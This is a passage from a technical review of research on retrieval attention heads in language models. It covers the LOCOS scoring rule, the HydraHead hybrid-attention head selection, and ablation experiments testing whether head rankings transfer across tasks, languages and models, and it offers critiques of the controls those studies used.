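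LOCOS counts only what a head adds when the model writes the answer, so a gather head that acts earlier in the prompt would score zero. It also ignores what later layers do with a head's output, which may favor heads near the end of the model. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are all in layers 29 to 34. Ye and colleagues report that the query-focused heads in the same model are in layers 17 to 20. The two methods may be identifying heads for different stages of the task, with the middle layers locating the evidence and the late layers turning it into an answer.

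### Ablating the heads that LOCOS finds

To test the ranking, the researchers replaced each selected head's query vector with its average over 50 other trials, so that where the head attended no longer depended on the question. They scored the model's answers on 800 new NoLiMa trials with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the correct one. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads altered.

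| Scoring rule | Data used to score heads | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | NoLiMa | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Same contrast, attention only | NoLiMa | – | 0.148 |
| Copying score | Ordinary needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score | NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left scores between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score to nearly zero in five of the six models tested and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B. The ablation had not made the models useless in general, since they could still answer questions from memory and do simple arithmetic about as well as before. Those questions were short, though, so they don't measure how well the models could still handle long texts.

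The random control isn't matched by layer. The researchers drew the random heads from the whole model, while the LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B are concentrated near the end of the model. Part of the difference could therefore come from disrupting late layers.

The evaluation also risks being circular. LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so removing them is bound to lower that logit, whether or not the heads retrieve anything. To address this, the researchers ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which also have large effects on the answer's logit, and found almost no harm. They take this as evidence that it matters where a contribution comes from.

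That control is weaker than it seems, because a head can get a negative score in two ways. It may promote the answer mainly from outside the needle, or it may read the needle and make the answer less likely. Removing heads of the second kind should do no harm even if the objection is right. A better control would use only heads that promote the answer mainly from outside the needle, matched to the LOCOS heads by layer and by the size of their contribution.

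Tests on MuSiQue and BABILong help with both problems, because the researchers hadn't used those tasks to choose heads. MuSiQue asks multi-step questions. BABILong hides a simple story in a long text and asks, for example, where a football is after several people have carried it. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, while ablating random heads changed each score by no more than 0.05. This is strong evidence that a ranking from artificial needles can identify heads that a model needs for more natural questions.

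The advantage over the copying score was less consistent across models. Ablating the LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the twelve comparisons (six models on two benchmarks). On MuSiQue, ablating the copying heads hurt both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B more than ablating the LOCOS heads did. On BABILong, ablating the copying heads slightly raised the scores of three models, whereas ablating the LOCOS heads lowered the scores of all six. MuSiQue questions often share names with the relevant paragraphs, which may be why the copying heads matter more there.

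Ablating the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though NoLiMa scores fell faster in every model. Many of these heads probably serve both literal and non-literal retrieval.

The results are also better evidence about the top heads as a group than about their order. The researchers ran activation patching on the same benchmark, restoring one head at a time in a run without a usable needle and measuring how far the right answer recovered. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Qwen3-8B, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.1 heads, so the methods agree to some extent, but the LOCOS score predicts a head's individual effect poorly.

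### Different data or a different scoring rule

The LOCOS experiments partly separate the two explanations. Scoring heads by copying on NoLiMa instead of the ordinary needle test, which changes only the data, made the ranking slightly worse. On the same NoLiMa data, replacing exact matches with the attention contrast lowered the score after ablation from 0.337 to 0.148, and adding what each head writes lowered it to 0.000. In Qwen3-8B, the scoring rule therefore accounts for the whole improvement, and more than half of it comes from no longer requiring an exact match.

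The improvement from measuring the output doesn't appear in every model. With 50 heads ablated, it was large in Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.077 with the LOCOS ranking and 0.346 with the attention-only ranking, but the two rankings did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B with 20 heads ablated, the attention-only ranking did more damage, leaving a score of 0.118 against 0.369 for LOCOS.

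Non-literal data may still be useful, but the copying score detects little copying on NoLiMa, where the best head averaged 0.03, compared with 0.97 on the ordinary needle test. The paper attributes this to heads attending to words other than the answer. The length of the answer may also contribute. The copying score is a share of the whole needle, so a head that copies an answer of two to five tokens from a 12-token needle could score at most 0.17 to 0.42. With so few copied tokens, chance would also have more influence on the order of the heads.

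LOCOS has not been run on ordinary needle data. If it found the same heads there, literal tests would be adequate once researchers had fixed the scoring rule. The query-focused and memory studies ran the equivalent experiment for their own scoring rules. In the table, higher scores are better, and the query-focused rows use heads chosen on a different real dataset from the one tested.

| Test of the ranking | Model | Copying score, needle data | New rule, needle data | New rule, new data |
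|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-focused heads, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| Query-focused heads, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Query-focused heads, LongMemEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Query-focused heads, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Memory allocation, LongBench | Llama-3-8B | 30.4 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Memory allocation, LongBench | Mistral-7B | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.4 |

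For the query-focused heads, most of the improvement came from the new rule. Moving from artificial needles to real questions added 1.2 points in one comparison and 0.3 to 0.5 in the other three. Fu and colleagues gained more from their new data than from their new rule, although the total improvement was small and the new data were still synthetic. Adding a reasoning step to a test may change which heads it selects more than making the wording realistic does.

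The CoRe experiments also suggest that the scoring rule affects which heads rank highest more than the choice of questions does. Tran and colleagues used the same Natural Questions examples for the query-focused and contrastive scores, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two top-eight lists shared only three heads. When they kept the contrastive rule and switched to questions about biomedicine, science, finance or fact-checking, at least six of the eight heads stayed the same, and average BEIR scores changed by no more than 0.3 points. The scoring rule makes less difference in a longer list, since the two rules agree on 27 of the top 32 heads.

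### Whether a dictionary scored by ablation has the same fault

A key-value test scored by ablation avoids the problem with the rule. A head gets a high score if removing it lowers accuracy, regardless of where it attends, what it writes or how early it acts. Ablation can therefore detect a gather head, which all four of the new scores would probably miss.

The data still has a problem, because the word in the question also appears in the dictionary, right next to the answer. Removing a head that connects "Dresden" with an opera house would not lower the model's score on this test, so the head would rank near the bottom even if the model needed it for ordinary questions.

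Some evidence suggests that this matters only modestly. Real questions added little to the query-focused ranking once the rule had changed, and the heads that LOCOS found on NoLiMa usually mattered for literal retrieval too. L17H24 also supports this, because it matters for both the dictionary and MMLU, where the right option may share no words with the question.

But none of these studies ranked heads by ablation on a literal test and then removed those heads on a non-literal one. The closest result, from Zamba2-7B, is less encouraging, because the top of the dictionary ranking included almost none of the heads that Bick and colleagues had chosen for MMLU.

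A small change to the dictionary would test this directly. One entry could read "Semper Opera House: 84", and the prompt could ask for the value of either "Semper Opera House" or the landmark in Dresden. The pairs, layout and right answer would stay the same. Ablating each head on both versions would show which heads matter only when the wording differs. Some of those heads might recall where the opera house is instead of finding its entry, so the experiment would also need to ablate them on a plain question about its location. Log-probabilities would be a better measure than accuracy, because small models may get too few of the harder questions right for accuracy to separate the heads.

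## Combining several probes to choose heads: HydraHead

A ranking from one synthetic test may favor heads that suit that test's content. In June 2026, researchers at Alibaba tried to reduce this risk by scoring heads on five needle tests and combining the results. They used the ranking to build *HydraHead*, a version of Qwen3-1.7B that keeps full attention in some of the model's 448 heads and replaces the rest with Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention. They found that which heads matter depends partly on the type of value hidden in the text, even under a fixed scoring rule. Heads chosen this way did much better than random ones, but all the long-context results come from the same kinds of needle test that produced the ranking.

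### Swapping the answer in a matched prompt

Each measurement uses two prompts that differ only in the hidden value. If the original prompt gives 5821 as the number for "river", the altered prompt gives a different number with the same token count. The researchers run the model on both prompts, then rerun the original with one head's output replaced by that head's output on the altered prompt.

They measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the swapped one:

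$$m = \frac{\sum_j \lambda^j \left(z_j[a_j^+] - z_j[a_j^-]\right)}{\sum_j \lambda^j}$$

Here $z_j[a_j^+]$ is the logit of the right token at position $j$ of the answer, and $z_j[a_j^-]$ is the logit of the swapped token. With $\lambda = 0.9$, each token counts 10% less than the one before it. The head's effect is the drop in $m$ as a share of the distance between the two prompts:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

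Here is an example with invented numbers and a two-token answer.

| Run | Logit difference, first token | Logit difference, second token | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Altered prompt | −5.9 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Original prompt, one head replaced | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The effect is $(5-4)/(5+5) = 0.1$, so replacing this head moves the model a tenth of the way toward the swapped answer. The researchers call a head critical if its effect is at least 0.01 in either direction.

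During the patched run, HydraHead holds the outputs of all later attention heads at their original values, so those heads can't compensate. Later MLPs can still respond. The result is the head's direct effect, which excludes anything it does through other heads.

A matched swap tests something narrower than zeroing does. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) reports that disrupting L5H6 and L6H1 in GPT-2 small made the model less likely to continue with a number, but replacing their outputs with those from another prompt containing a number had no effect. The two heads seem to signal that a number comes next without determining which one.

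The swap also misses heads that only affect where later heads attend. Both prompts put the same key in the same place, so such a head gives the same output on both and scores about zero. These heads can be important. In GPT-2 small, the heads that direct the name movers' attention send information about both the repeated name and its position, and Wang and colleagues found that the position had more than twice the effect on the model's answer. Exchanging the keys of two needles, instead of changing a value, would detect heads like these.

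### Tracing the heads that feed other heads

A gather head influences the answer only through another head, so with later attention held fixed, its direct effect is zero. To find such heads, the researchers use *path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced. It measures how much one head affects the answer through another:

1. Run both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the upstream head set to its output on the altered prompt and the other heads held fixed. Record the input that the downstream head would now receive.
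3. Run the original prompt once more, change only that input, and measure the effect on the answer.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which starts with the heads that affect the output directly, then finds the heads that feed them, and continues backward. For HydraHead, new contributions became negligible after about two rounds. This procedure can find a gather head because the head's output changes with the hidden value.

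To save computation, the researchers first patch all the heads in a layer together, then test individual heads only in the layers that pass this screen. A layer could fail the screen because its heads cancel one another out. For example, in GPT-2 small, L10H0 promotes the correct name while L10H7 opposes it.

### From five tests to one ranking

The five needle tests come from a benchmark that Hsieh, Sun and colleagues introduced in *RULER* (2024). In its standard settings, they differ as follows:

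| Test | Surrounding text | Hidden entries | Type of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 1 | Repeated filler sentences | 1 | 7-digit number |
| Single 2 | Essays | 1 | 7-digit number |
| Single 3 | Essays | 1 | 32-digit UUID |
| Multi 1 | Essays | 4 | 7-digit number |
| Multi 2 | None, only other entries | As many as fit | 7-digit number |

All five tests use words as keys. Multi 2 is the closest to the dictionary that Bick and colleagues used, because its whole input consists of competing entries. The researchers used eight pairs of prompts per test, each about 4,000 tokens long.

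A head's retrieval score is the larger of its direct effect and its effect through other heads, multiplied by the share of the five tests on which it reaches 0.01. Multiplying by this share lowers the rank of heads that matter on only one test. The paper doesn't define the "union" it takes of the effects across tests, so the invented example below uses each head's largest effect.

| Head | Largest effect | Tests on which it reaches 0.01 | Score |
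|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, direct | 5 of 5 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.30, direct | 1 of 5 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.06, through other heads | 4 of 5 | 0.048 |

Head B has by far the largest effect but ranks second, because it matters on only one test.

The final ranking is supposed to average this score with a similar one for "general ability", after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't give details of the second score, and its description of the experimental settings mentions only the needle tests, so it is unclear how much the final ranking depends on those tests.

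### Stability across samples and lengths

The ranking from six samples had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from 32, and the correlation leveled off by 12 samples. The ranking is surprisingly stable given that about 90% of the model's heads have effects below 0.005. Using logits instead of accuracy probably helps. The 0.92 is slightly too high if the six samples were also among the 32.

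The researchers also compared rankings made at different input lengths with one made at 16,000 tokens. The top 32 heads stayed largely the same, but their order shifted at intermediate lengths. Bayram likewise found only modest changes across sets of contexts, counting 81 to 95 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B and 58 to 64 in Qwen2.5-7B. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses a single long text to choose heads because it found consistent scores across documents in two larger Qwen3 models.

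Natural questions may require more data. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) ranks the heads of one layer on two sets of multi-step questions. The top eight matched the paper's reference list after 100 questions from 2Wiki and 250 from MuSiQue. An exact match is a stricter criterion than a high rank correlation, because it fails if even one head is wrong, so the sample sizes aren't directly comparable. Encouragingly, both sets eventually selected the same eight heads.

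### Numbers and UUIDs select different heads

The critical heads overlapped substantially across the five needle tests. The overlap was greatest among the tests with numbers, while the UUID results diverged. The researchers therefore combined the heads from all five tests.

This is direct evidence that a ranking depends on the content of the test. Single 2 and Single 3 have the same kind of surrounding text and the same kind of key, and the researchers scored the same model with the same rule, so only the value differs. The number tests vary the surrounding text and the number of entries, yet their rankings agree better. Sampling error would affect the number tests as well, so it probably doesn't explain the pattern. A failure to find UUIDs doesn't explain it either, because Qwen3-1.7B scored 100% on the three single-needle tests at this length.

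However, the paper gives no figures for the overlap, and a UUID is much longer than a seven-digit number. If each digit were one token, the first seven would account for all the weight in a number's score but only about 54% in a UUID's. Once the model has written part of a UUID, induction heads can copy the rest. The UUID test may therefore favor heads that continue a copy over heads that find the right entry. A test with 32-digit numbers would separate the effect of length from the effect of the characters used.

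The difference also appears in model performance. Hsieh and colleagues found that Yi-34B retrieved numbers almost perfectly but did worse on other value types. Its performance dropped most on UUIDs, which it sometimes failed to write out in full when the input was very long.

A dictionary of words and short numbers probably selects heads similar to those the number tests select. If a longer random string changes the list, answers made up of names or phrases could change it too, but none of the five tests includes such answers.

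### Where the important heads are

The researchers classified heads by their average effect across input lengths. Only 29 of the 448 heads (6.5%) were critical. The researchers consider the 407 heads with effects below 0.005 safe to replace.

Importance was also uneven within layers. The Gini coefficient measures this on a scale where 0 means all heads matter equally and values near 1 mean one head accounts for nearly everything. The mean across layers was 0.622, about what a layer would score if six of its 16 heads shared all the importance equally (0.625). Values ranged from 0.399 to 0.915, but the lowest is less informative because random noise of the same size in every head would give about 0.4.

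HydraHead concludes that retrieval depends on heads scattered within layers, not on whole layers, so designers of a hybrid model should choose heads individually. However, these heads also cluster by depth. All the layers that the paper lists as mixing critical and replaceable heads are in the last third of the model.

To check the scores against actual answers, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their outputs on the altered prompts. Doing this for about 1% of the heads reduced needle accuracy from near perfect to a small fraction. Doing it for the same number of random heads had almost no effect on accuracy at first and reduced it much less throughout.

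This confirms that the top heads strongly influence the answer, but replacing heads is a harsher test than removing them, because each replaced head supplies information about the wrong number. The paper also doesn't report whether the random heads came from the same late layers as the critical ones.

### Ranked and random heads at the same budget

To test the selection, the researchers built five hybrids with the same design and training, each with full attention in 112 heads, a quarter of the total. The single-needle and multi-needle scores come from the same five kinds of test used for the ranking, but with longer inputs. The reasoning benchmarks are natural tasks with short inputs. The harder group is MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and MBPP (short programming problems), and the easier group is LAMBADA plus five of the knowledge tasks from the 2025 dictionary experiment.

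| Choice of 112 heads | Single needle, 16K–32K tokens | Single needle, 64K–256K | Multi-needle, 16K–32K | Multi-needle, 64K–256K | Harder reasoning | Easier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 27.4 | 13.7 | 28.7 | 62.6 |
| Four random heads per layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.7 | 17.4 | 27.9 | 63.0 |
| Random heads from the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 26.2 | 62.4 |
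| Top four in each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 35.1 | 16.0 | 31.9 | 62.2 |
| Top 112 overall | 98.7 | 81.7 | 38.4 | 25.9 | 31.7 | 62.7 |

The ten-head students lacked this control, and the overall ranking clearly does better on needle tests. The most revealing comparison is between the top four heads and four random heads in each layer, because it changes which heads keep full attention but not how many do at each depth. The ranked heads did better at up to 32,000 tokens and gained four points on harder reasoning, but they had no advantage on longer inputs. The large improvement on longer inputs came only when the researchers used the ranking to reallocate full attention between layers.

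Much of the long-context benefit may therefore come from putting full attention at the right depth. The paper doesn't compare the top 112 heads with the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer, which would show how much the choice of individual heads contributes.

The poor result for heads chosen at random from the whole model is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that random selection can leave whole layers without full attention. But a random choice of 112 heads would leave only about 0.25 layers without it on average, and the ranked selection also leaves some layers without it. The paper gives one result per strategy, so an unlucky draw or training run may explain part of the gap.

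The gain on harder reasoning is the best sign of transfer to natural tasks, but the "general ability" score may have contributed to it. On the easier tasks, the choice of heads made almost no difference.

### One full-attention head in eight

The abstract reports that HydraHead with full attention in one head out of eight matches the long-context performance of a hybrid with full attention in one layer out of four. Their averages over five needle tests and five input lengths are close, at 54.3 and 55.6. On harder reasoning, HydraHead scored 29.5 and the layer-based hybrid scored 19.8.

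To get this result, the researchers required every layer to keep at least one full-attention head, which meant passing over higher-ranked heads in other layers. Without this rule, the average for the top 56 heads works out at only 42.9. The ranking was therefore not enough by itself to choose a small set. How much it added is unknown, because there is no comparison with heads chosen at random under the same rule.

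Some of these differences may also be due to chance. Without the rule, cutting full attention further, to one head in ten, raised the single-needle score at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens from 81.4 to 89.1. Giving fewer heads full attention should not improve retrieval, so a gap of several points between two hybrids may reflect the training more than the choice of heads.

The two designs in the one-in-eight comparison also use different kinds of linear attention as replacements. The layer-based hybrid uses lightning attention and scored 85.0 on single needles beyond 32,000 tokens, while a similar layer-based hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored only 7.0. The researchers chose the stronger version, which is fair for comparing finished models, but the result doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing heads instead of layers.

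Counting heads can also exaggerate the memory savings. In Qwen3-1.7B, two heads share each stored set of keys and values, so replacing only one of them saves no cache memory. This is probably why HydraHead needs 35% of the original cache when it keeps 25% of the heads. A hybrid that keeps 25% of the layers needs 25% of the cache.

The researchers acknowledge that a working hybrid needs more full-attention heads than the 6.5% they call critical, since performance already suffers when about 10% keep full attention. They suggest that the scores may be incomplete or that the training can't yet cope with so few full-attention heads. At the standard budget of 112 full-attention heads, at least 71 must have average retrieval effects below 0.005, so the model's good results are only weak evidence that the 29 critical heads are sufficient.

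### Natural tasks

On the four harder reasoning benchmarks, a HydraHead model with 112 full-attention heads averaged 31.0, compared with 19.8 for the lightning hybrid. Almost all of this advantage came from BBH, GSM8K and MBPP, which require the model to write out its answers. On MMLU, HydraHead scored 49.9 and the lightning hybrid scored 48.8.

Long-range retrieval heads may contribute little to this advantage. Another hybrid combined Gated DeltaNet with attention to only the most recent 4,000 tokens. It scored 47.3 on the same benchmarks but 3.7 on single-needle retrieval beyond 32,000 tokens. Short reasoning problems seem to need precise attention to nearby text, which this hybrid had in every layer.

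After training on more than 15 billion tokens, HydraHead scored 94.5% on single needles at 256,000 tokens, where the original Qwen3-1.7B scored zero. Its coverage on the harder reasoning benchmarks was 93.7%, but its GSM8K score was 52.8, against 69.5 for the original. The researchers also changed the training data and settings for this version, so these results don't measure the benefit of the head selection.

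None of the evaluations combines a long input with a natural task. Hsieh and colleagues caution that RULER is a convenient check but doesn't replace more realistic tests. When they compared eight models, the needle tests clustered separately from question answering.

*BOSCH* (2026) compares several ways of choosing heads at equal budgets on LongBench's more natural tasks, using four Qwen3 models, including the 1.7B version. Its unselected heads attend only to recent tokens, whereas HydraHead's use linear attention, so the results may not apply to HydraHead. Running the five HydraHead selections on LongBench would show whether the advantage on needle tests extends to real documents.

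## Ablating one task's heads and testing on other tasks and models

A direct way to test whether rankings transfer is to rank heads on one natural task, remove the top ones, and measure accuracy on other natural tasks. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues did this in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, using eight fact-extraction tasks and three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Removing one task's top heads generally lowered accuracy on the other tasks too. This could mean that the tasks share heads, or that accuracy on some tasks collapses under almost any ablation.

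### A table of sources and targets

Each task asks for a fact from a 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anand and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each task and model by query-focused score, which measures attention from the question to the evidence. They then removed the top $K$ heads for each task in turn (the *source*) and measured accuracy on all eight tasks (the *targets*), which gives an eight-by-eight table for each model.

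Here is a smaller table with invented numbers, showing how many points of accuracy each target loses.

| Heads removed | City of headquarters | Name of auditor | Total revenue | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top heads for city | 12 | 30 | 60 | 34 |
| Top heads for auditor | 9 | 33 | 57 | 33 |
| Top heads for revenue | 9 | 27 | 66 | 34 |
| *Column mean* | 10 | 30 | 61 | |

A row mean measures how disruptive a source's heads are, and a column mean measures how vulnerable a target is. In this example, each target loses the most when its own heads are ablated, but ablating the heads on the other lists does nearly as much damage. Anand and colleagues also find that the effects of ablation transfer broadly across tasks within each model.

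All eight tasks use the same type of document and require finding a stated fact. They are therefore more similar to each other than looking up values in a made-up dictionary is to answering MMLU questions, and the experiment doesn't test a ranking from a synthetic task.

### Comparing the tables between models

Anand and colleagues also checked whether the same sources and targets stand out in different models. They report the squared correlation, $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight line can predict from another's. For the disruptiveness of sources, $R^2$ was between 0.02 and 0.15 across pairs of models, after correcting for the number of heads removed. They needed this correction because removing more heads would do more harm in every model, which would create a correlation by itself. For the targets that collapse, $R^2$ was between 0.18 and 0.59.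 They conclude that the models extract facts with different populations of heads, but that the same tasks are vulnerable across models.

With only eight tasks, the two ranges are hard to tell apart. Two unrelated lists of eight numbers have an average $R^2$ of $1/7$, or about 0.14, and $R^2$ must reach 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level. The source results and the weakest target result are therefore about what chance would produce. Pooling several ablation sizes would add data points, but they would come from the same eight tasks and overlapping sets of heads.

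Broad transfer within each model could by itself produce the weak correlation between models, so that correlation also isn't good evidence that the models use different heads. If all eight tasks in a model depend on nearly the same heads, ablating any task's list will do about the same damage, like the rows in the invented table with means of 34, 33 and 34. The remaining differences between rows are then mostly noise, which won't correlate with the noise in another model.

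Comparing whole tasks at least avoids matching individual heads by number. Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that these numbers are arbitrary in separately trained models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes five better grounds for calling components in two models equivalent: their function, when they develop in training, their position, their interactions with other components, and their weights. The filings experiment compares only function, measured by how ablation affects accuracy.

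Another experiment suggests that ablation can damage different tasks in different models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) used SST-2, film-review sentences labeled by sentiment, to find heads that help a model recognize what kind of label a task requires. Ablating the top 3% in three Llama models reduced accuracy to nearly zero on three of six other datasets, including MR, also film reviews. In Yi-34B, the same procedure damaged SNLI, a test of logical inference between sentences, rather than MR. Similarity to the source task therefore doesn't reliably predict which tasks ablation will damage. Near-zero accuracy is well below chance on a task with two or three labels, so the Llama models had probably stopped giving valid labels.

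### Shared heads or fragile tasks

A task can be fragile for reasons unrelated to the heads it uses. A nine-digit revenue figure is wrong if any digit is wrong, but a model might still name a city correctly after the same amount of damage. A table of raw drops can't distinguish this fragility from dependence on shared heads.

The nine numbers in the invented table could reflect either shared heads or fragility, but a matched random control can distinguish the two. Suppose the table had another row, for random heads from the same layers. If that row read 1, 2 and 4, ablating the ranked heads would do an average of 9, 28 and 57 points more damage, and the tasks would clearly depend on heads that the lists share. If it read 9, 27 and 56, the additional damage would be only 1, 3 and 5 points, and fragility would explain nearly all of the pattern.

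Anand and colleagues describe random controls for a separate patching experiment. Restoring the original outputs of the query-focused heads recovered much or nearly all of the log-probability lost to ablation, while restoring bottom-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not. This is evidence that the query-focused heads carry information about the answer, although restoring an ablated head's output also partly undoes the ablation. The experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy each task would lose if random heads were ablated, and the fragility explanation depends on that number.

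Models seem to fail some benchmarks whichever components researchers remove. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) switched off groups of components in two hybrid models. GSM8K scores fell to 0% in nearly every case, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions, usually fell by less than 6%. In one model, the TruthfulQA score rose by 4.1% with the SSM components off. These ablations are much harsher than removing a few dozen heads, so they show that some tasks are more fragile than others, but not how much this fragility contributes to the results of a typical head ablation.

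In the HeadMem experiments by Ma and colleagues, general damage grew quickly with the number of heads masked. Masking 16 random heads in Llama-3.1-8B typically lowered the score by about three points from the original 82.5. With 64 random heads masked, the median score across ten sets was 48.2. Masking the 64 top-ranked heads left a score of 7.1, so the ranking mattered, but random masking alone accounts for nearly half of that 75-point drop. A source-by-target table made with a large $K$ could therefore reflect general fragility much more than one made with a small $K$.

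The number of random sets also limits how strong the comparison can be. Even if a ranked set does more damage than all ten random sets, there is a 1 in 11 probability of that happening by chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ma and colleagues compared the top 16 heads with 23 random sets. Masking the ranked heads lowered the score from 71.5 to 44.1, below every random set (median 64.2), which has a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. Both tests used the same family of questions for ranking and masking, so they show that the heads are necessary for those questions, not that the ranking transfers to other tasks.

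Hard tasks can have the opposite problem and appear robust to ablation because their scores have little room to fall. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), two models answering counting and ordering questions without written reasoning scored 13% to 29% before ablation, and the effect of ablating the selected heads was hard to distinguish from that of ablating random ones. With written reasoning, the models' accuracy at retrieving the next item was 69% to 100% before ablation, and ablating enough of the selected heads reduced it more than ablating layer-matched random heads.

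*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identifies heads through which irrelevant text interferes with a model's answer. Switching off a fixed set of about 1% of the heads recovered between 48.5% and 63.3% of the accuracy lost to distracting text on each of four tasks. General damage from ablation should lower scores, so this improvement is better evidence of a shared function than another large drop would be. However, the result applies to heads that spread distractions, not heads that retrieve answers.

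### Five languages and a random control

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, ranked heads by copying score on needle tests in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. A head qualified if its average score was at least 0.01. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.6% of the heads that qualified in at least one language qualified in all five. The share was 45.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.5% in the smaller Phi-3.5. The needles were translations of the same three sentences, so these tests differ less than separate tasks would.

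They then masked 25 heads and ran four ordinary benchmarks. MGSM is a translated version of GSM8K, and MMLU-ProX contains multiple-choice questions that require reasoning. For MLQA and XQuAD, the model has to find the answer in a passage. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost on average, with negative values for improvements. The last column is the effect $E$ of a head set, which is the difference between the other two columns.

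| Benchmark | 25 random heads | 25 retrieval heads | Additional drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 8.70 | 21.80 | 13.10 |
| MMLU-ProX | 3.79 | 17.22 | 13.43 |
| MLQA | −1.03 | 4.82 | 5.85 |
| XQuAD | −1.57 | 5.25 | 6.82 |

The raw drops make retrieval heads look 4.5 times as important for MGSM as for MLQA. Subtracting the damage from ablating random heads reduces that ratio to 2.2. This control removes much of the contrast between the tasks but leaves good evidence that the ranking transfers to all four.

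A raw drop in score can be misleading without a comparison to masking random heads. Masking retrieval heads lowered the Swahili MGSM score by 29.2 points, the largest drop of the four languages tested, but masking random heads lowered it by 20.8. The difference of 8.4 points is the smallest of the four. In English, masking retrieval heads lowered the score by 17.2 points and masking random heads lowered it by 4.0, a difference of 13.2.

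The results for random heads are erratic. In Qwen2.5-7B, the German MMLU-ProX score fell by 10.6 points with 15 random heads masked, 1.0 with 25 and 4.8 with 50. The set of 15 may have included a head that matters for German, so it is better to average over several random sets. Masking 15 retrieval heads did no more damage on average than masking 15 random heads on any of the four benchmarks in this model. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered MMLU-ProX by 24.2 points, against 2.9 for random heads, so a transfer test that masks too few heads can miss a real effect.

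Patel and colleagues also looked for what they call retrieval-transition heads, which connect evidence in one language to an answer in another. To find them, they used an English needle for most target languages and a Chinese needle when the target was English. Masking 25 of these heads in Llama lowered the average MGSM score by 54.0 points, far more than masking ordinary retrieval heads, even though each question and its answer were in the same language.

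But some of this damage is incoherent output rather than failed retrieval. Patel and colleagues used another model to classify the answers that Qwen2.5-7B got right before masking and wrong after either kind of head was masked. On German MMLU-ProX, 64% of the failures were incoherent text when transition heads were masked, compared with 13% for ordinary retrieval heads. A random control can show that specific heads matter for a task, but researchers still have to examine the errors to learn what those heads contribute.

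### Spoken numbers, displayed numbers and pictures

In their tests with numbers hidden in videos, Wang and colleagues presented the same six-digit number either as speech or in a banner that appeared for one second. They kept the background video, insertion point, question and answer the same. They scored each head by its attention from the question to the number, minus its attention to the same place when the question was uninformative.

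In all eight models tested, the rankings for spoken and displayed numbers had a Spearman correlation between 0.88 and 0.92. The two rankings shared 69% to 83% of their top 5% of heads, whereas fewer than three heads would be shared by chance. *The Intrusion Pathway* also compared rankings from random halves of a single dataset to estimate roughly the highest correlation one could expect, and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

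This is some of the strongest evidence for rank agreement, but the tests differ only slightly. The question was always "What is the secret number?", and the score measures attention from those words, so similar queries probably explain part of the agreement. The correlations were lower when Wang and colleagues compared spoken digits with natural images as the hidden item. They conclude that the choice of heads depends more on what the model must retrieve than on whether the input is audio or visual. The HydraHead results for numbers and UUIDs also support this.

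Rankings also hold when developers adapt a model to new kinds of input. On text retrieval tasks, the SALMONN audio-visual models had correlations of at least 0.97 with the vision-language models they came from. The audio-visual models inherit their weights from those models, so it makes sense to compare heads with the same number, unlike in the filings experiment, where the models were trained separately.

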